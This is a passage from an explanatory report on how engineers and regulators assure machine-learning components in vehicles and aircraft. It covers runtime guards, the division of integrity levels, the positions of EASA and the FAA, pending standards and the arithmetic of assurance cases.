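Engineers can assess a possibly perfect check separately from the model, because the check's probability of imperfection does not depend on the model. After a model update, they have to measure only the model's new failure rate and confirm that the model and the check still share no cause of failure. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess any other check together with the model every time the model changes. If the target is one failure in a million encounters, each update requires another 3 million encounters.

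Testing the parts still helps explain why a system fails. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analyzing and testing the whole system first, then examining the learned components in detail. Running the old and new versions on the same scenarios, as in the Terrosi experiment, also shows which crashes are new. A few thousand scenarios may be enough to show that an update has made the check less effective, but they are far too few to show that a rare failure has become rarer.

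Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether developers would make the problem worse by using the monitor's alarms to train the driver. The car would learn to avoid situations that trigger the alarm, which should prevent many crashes. But a growing share of the remaining crashes would be ones the monitor fails to detect, and its coverage could approach zero. The car might still be safer overall, but engineers could no longer rely on the monitor as a backup.

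Frequent updates also give developers more chances to pass a test by luck. A version that fails at exactly the maximum permitted rate has about a 5% chance of passing a test with 95% confidence. If developers test up to 20 such versions and release the first one that passes, they have a 64% chance of releasing one. Assessors therefore need to know about the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

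## What do regulators and standards accept as evidence?

Testing rarely provides enough data to confirm the very low failure rates that safety-critical systems need. Regulators therefore also examine how developers built a system and how its parts protect one another. A post-processing stage can help with approval by lowering the calculated failure probability, and it may also allow developers to build the component it guards to a less demanding standard. For machine-learning components in aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the lower probability but has so far been reluctant to relax the standard.

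### How architecture earns credit

Safety standards rate each function by how dangerous its failure would be. The National Academies describe four safety integrity levels, from level 1, which might suit traffic lights at a junction, to level 4, which aircraft flight controls would need. A higher level requires more redundancy, stricter design rules and more rigorous testing. Aviation has its own development assurance levels, from A (failure would be catastrophic) to E (failure would not affect safety). Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, a level A program must meet 71 objectives and a level D program 26.

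An assurance level for software describes how carefully developers worked, not how often the program fails. Pai explains that aviation authorities set numerical failure targets for hardware but deliberately avoid them for software. Instead, they require software developers to follow a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes, which becomes stricter as the possible harm increases.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, has explicit rules for dividing a safety requirement between parts. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and below ASIL A ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Engineers may divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts as D and QM, C and A, or B and B. Each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone.

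Suppose failing to brake for a pedestrian is an ASIL D hazard in a driverless car, and a radar-based emergency brake guards the camera system. If engineers develop the radar brake to ASIL D, ordinary quality management is enough for the camera system. They should not reverse these levels, because the protecting part should carry the higher one.

The aviation guideline ARP4754 has similar rules but sets a minimum level. If a function's failure would be catastrophic and one part performs it alone, that part needs level A. If the function would fail only if several independent parts all failed, engineers can develop one part to level A and the others to level C or higher, or develop two parts to level B.

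These rules suit parts that fail because of broken hardware or programming mistakes. A carefully developed guard that shares nothing with the main system will probably work when the main system fails in one of these ways. But a radar braking program with no bugs still can't brake for a child the radar doesn't detect. So whatever the guard's integrity level, its coverage, meaning the share of the main system's failures it catches, has to be measured.

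### Standards for cars and for general use

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A camera model that runs as its developers built it but misses a man in a dark coat has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case and other hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for a situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

Burton explains that ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures. Developers also set validation targets, which are measurable results they can use to argue that the system meets the criterion. The standard has no integrity levels that a post-processing stage could reduce, so developers can claim credit for such a stage only if it lowers the remaining risk.

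ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training data, architecture, testing and monitoring in operation, and requires developers to combine their evidence into an assurance argument. It is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary form of standard, and leaves the numerical targets to developers.

For other industries, ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 5469 in January 2024. It contains advice but no requirements. It classifies AI components by their role and by how well existing methods can assure them, and it describes supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits. If a conventional guard performs the whole safety function and the AI component cannot interfere with it, the component is not part of the safety function. The follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn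 this advice into requirements.

This classification can spare engineers much of the work of assuring a camera model. But the radar brake then has to be good enough for every pedestrian, because engineers can no longer assume in the safety argument that the camera will detect any of them.

### The dispute over bounded behaviour

ASTM F3269 is the aviation standard that relies most on guards. ASTM, an American standards organisation, published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and revised it in 2021 to cover aircraft more generally. It describes the same kind of design as Simplex. Developers who have assured the monitor, the switch and the backup controller by accepted methods may be able to use a complex function that they have not assured that way. An appendix to the 2017 edition applies the design to a human pilot, with a guard that, much like Auto GCAS, prevents flight into terrain.

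Cima and colleagues reject this as a general solution for neural networks. In their joint project for EASA and Daedalean, which ended in 2021, they concluded that the network, its tracking or filtering, and its detector of unfamiliar inputs together need a high assurance level. Adding an ASTM-style wrapper cannot lower that level. They note that EASA did not recognise the 2017 standard as an acceptable means of compliance, an approved way to meet its rules.

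Besides their practical objections to monitors and backup controllers, they argue that the wrapper duplicates work developers must do anyway. They propose learning assurance instead, a planned process for showing that a trained model performs well enough on new inputs. This process already puts limits on the network's behaviour. The detector of unfamiliar inputs is itself a runtime monitor, and developers can analyse it with the same statistical methods as the network.

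Learning assurance limits the average error over inputs that resemble the development data, and that average can be low even if the network performs poorly at dusk. A wrapper limits every command, whatever the network outputs, provided its own measurements and equations are correct. Refusing to give any credit to a guard like Auto GCAS, which has a reliable map and a safe manoeuvre, seems too strict. Refusing credit is much easier to justify when the guard for a pedestrian detector has to find the same pedestrians.

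The report is not binding, and under its disclaimer it creates no expectation about future approvals. Cima and colleagues leave open whether later work could produce a way to give credit for a wrapper.

### Has EASA changed its position?

Under its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, EASA will initially accept only applications in which the AI/ML constituent contains no level A or B items. It also does not allow developers to reduce the assurance level of any item within the constituent. Post-processing is part of the constituent, so using a filter after Pai's sign detector does not allow a lower assurance level for the detector's network. EASA cites limited operational experience as a reason for these limits and promises to revisit them.

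The rules for a guard outside the constituent are less clear. Suppose a landing function could fail catastrophically, and engineers want to protect a learned runway detector with a conventional level A guard. ARP4754 would allow level C for the detector. EASA tells applicants to use ARP4754, with adaptations, to allocate levels down to the constituent as a whole, so a level C constituent might be acceptable.

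Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, give a stricter interpretation in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They say a machine-learning component does not get a lower assurance level merely because it belongs to a larger system. Under this interpretation, the runway detector would need level A, and EASA would not currently accept it. An applicant would have to settle which interpretation applies with EASA before designing the system, because the answer determines whether the detector can be used at all.

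EASA is more generous about probabilities. It suggests a procedure for deriving safety requirements, which in shortened form is:

1. Describe the model and its processing stages, and list the ways in which the constituent can fail.
2. Measure the model's performance and convert it into a probability for each kind of failure.
3. Add a margin, because the model may do worse on new inputs than on the development data.
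4. Analyse the post-processing to show how it changes these probabilities.
5. Find the conditions in which large errors cluster, and add limits or other protection for them.

A filter can make a weaker model acceptable, but developers must still build that model with the same rigour. EASA acknowledges that connecting probabilities in machine learning with safety analyses is difficult and needs further research.

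Under the guidance, additional protection in the system architecture may also compensate for meeting the learning assurance or explainability objectives only in part, but not for an incomplete safety assessment. This goes somewhat further than the 2021 report, but it still does not lower the assurance level.

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until August on a proposed third issue of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a human present.

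EASA (2026) describes its current approach in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities and mentions no relaxation of the limits on assurance levels. It does give credit for independent checking of a separate category, the AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work, which may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Few runtime monitors could meet that condition, since they catch only some of a model's errors.

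### Case-by-case approval and an unfinished standard

The FAA starts from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how an applicant proposes a learned function under the existing rules and agrees with the FAA on how to show compliance. The agreement is recorded in an "issue paper". The FAA begins with low-risk functions and models that no longer learn in operation.

Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The company submitted the network's design and intended conditions of use, a description of its training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved the method of compliance. The function is level D because it only advises the pilot, who decides whether to follow the recommendation. Because the pilot acts as the guard, the case sets little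 precedent for an automatic guard.

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are waiting for a common industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which the standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE have been developing since 2019. In August 2025, the two organisations planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

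For now, developers have objectives but little official advice on how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* also finds the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine-learning systems.

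### Giving a learned part a failure target

In the analysis of the taxiing aircraft, Pai tries to supply one of the missing methods. Safety engineers calculate an aircraft function's failure probability with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could make it fail. The tree normally includes hardware failures but not software errors, which engineers address through assurance levels. Pai adds an event for the learned component's insufficient performance and assigns it a probability.

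Setting a target error rate for a machine-learning component departs from normal practice but is reasonable. Although a fixed model is deterministic, it has a long-run error rate in use that engineers can estimate and compare with the target. The component also needs an assurance level, because a low measured error rate doesn't show that developers controlled their data and software properly.

Pai allows the measured per-image miss rate to differ from the true rate by 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between the required 10% and the tolerable 12.4%. A standard inequality shows that with 26,393 independent test images, the chance of a larger difference is at most 1 in 1,000.

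If the model misses 10% of the signs in that test, its true miss rate is therefore very probably below 11.2%. At that 11.2% rate, if misses were independent, the six-out-of-twelve filter would fail to confirm a sign about once in 10,000 times, half as often as the target allows. Real misses tend to repeat, so the whole component still needs its own test on video sequences.

Pai cautiously uses a single-channel example, in which the failure of any element disables the function. The learned component therefore gets a stricter target than it would if there were a redundant channel. The method is not yet a standard, but Pai reports that elements of the work have informed the committees responsible for ARP6983 and ED-324.

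### The shape of an assurance case

Developers in many industries present their evidence as an assurance case, also called a safety case. The National Academies stress that such a case depends on the system operating in conditions similar to those its designers considered. The case also needs a target for tolerable risk. This target differs between applications, and the National Academies think engineers, companies, regulators and the public should discuss it together.

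Burton proposes a structure for learned components. It begins with a safety contract, which states what the component must do whenever certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. The evidence then falls into four categories:

- direct measurements of how often the component violates the contract
- tests for particular weaknesses of the model, such as runs of consecutive errors
- the effectiveness of the measures that work during operation, including post-processing
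- the measures that developers took during design, such as improving the training data

For each class of error, developers set a target for the model and a minimum coverage for the measures that act during operation. If the evidence shows that the model and the measures meet all these figures, developers infer that the whole component meets its acceptance criterion. Burton calls this inference inductive, meaning the evidence supports the conclusion without proving it, and wants the remaining "leap of faith" to be as small as possible.

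Burton's framework gives no values for these figures. As an illustration, suppose the pedestrian detector misses 1,000 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters, and the acceptance criterion allows 100 failures. The engineers identify three classes of miss and rely on a radar check for all three.

| Class of miss | Misses by the model | Required coverage | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing at dusk | 600 | 95% | 30 |
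| Low sun shining into the camera | 300 | 98% | 6 |
| Pedestrian partly hidden by a parked car | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| **All classes** | **1,000** | **92.4%** | **76** |

Separate figures are more useful than the average of 92.4%. Engineers can use them, but not the average alone, to calculate that if dusk misses double in winter, 106 misses will be left and the car will no longer meet its criterion. The table also shows where improvement would help most. Partly hidden pedestrians account for only a tenth of the model's misses but more than half of those that remain.

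The coverage figures form only part of the assurance case. The complete argument needs at least these claims:

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The list includes every important class of miss | Hazard analysis, searches for difficult situations, incident records |
| The model's miss rate in each class is within its limit | Tests on representative image sequences |
| The check reaches the required coverage in each class | Tests on misses by this version of the model |
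| The model and the check do not share causes of failure | Analysis of shared parts and conditions, counts of joint failures |
| The fallback prevents harm after a true alarm | Braking tests at different speeds and on wet roads |
| Unnecessary fallbacks rarely cause harm | False-alarm rates in normal traffic, tests with vehicles behind |
| The assumptions remain true in use | Monitoring after release |

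### Claims that often lack evidence

Developers usually measure the model's error rate, and many measure a check's coverage. They more often assume than verify that the parts are independent, that the list of errors is complete and that the fallback is safe. Much of the research described in earlier sections makes at least one of these assumptions.

EASA tells applicants to check that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. This is hard because when errors are rare, even a tiny correlation can greatly increase the rate of joint failures. Suppose the camera model and a radar detector each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. A correlation of only 0.01 between their misses doubles that rate. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint miss rate. Using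 different suppliers or programming teams is therefore weak evidence of independence unless engineers also count joint failures.

No test can show that a list of error classes is complete. ISO 21448 accounts for this with a separate category for unknown hazardous situations, which developers have to search for and reduce. In the example, the three known classes leave 24 failures in the allowance. If 10 people in 100,000 encounters are sitting or lying on the road, and both the camera model and the radar check miss them, this one class missing from the list uses up more than 40% of the remaining allowance.

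Burton recommends that engineers work forward from possible weaknesses of the model to the failures they could cause, and trace failures found in testing back to their causes. EASA wants applicants to record operational data after approval and repeat the original safety analysis with it. This can reveal a forgotten class, though sometimes only after an accident.

Fallback failures also count toward the 24 allowed. The radar check catches 924 misses, and if the fallback fails after 5% of true alarms, as in the earlier calculation, it adds 46 failures. That brings the total to 122, so the car does not meet its target even though the radar check achieves every required coverage. To meet the target, the fallback must fail after fewer than 2.6% of true alarms, even if false alarms and forgotten classes cause no failures.

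If the fallback is a person, the evidence has to show that they can take over in practice. In its 2026 paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operation. For a driver, developers could answer this by measuring how quickly and how well people respond to an alarm after an hour with nothing to do.
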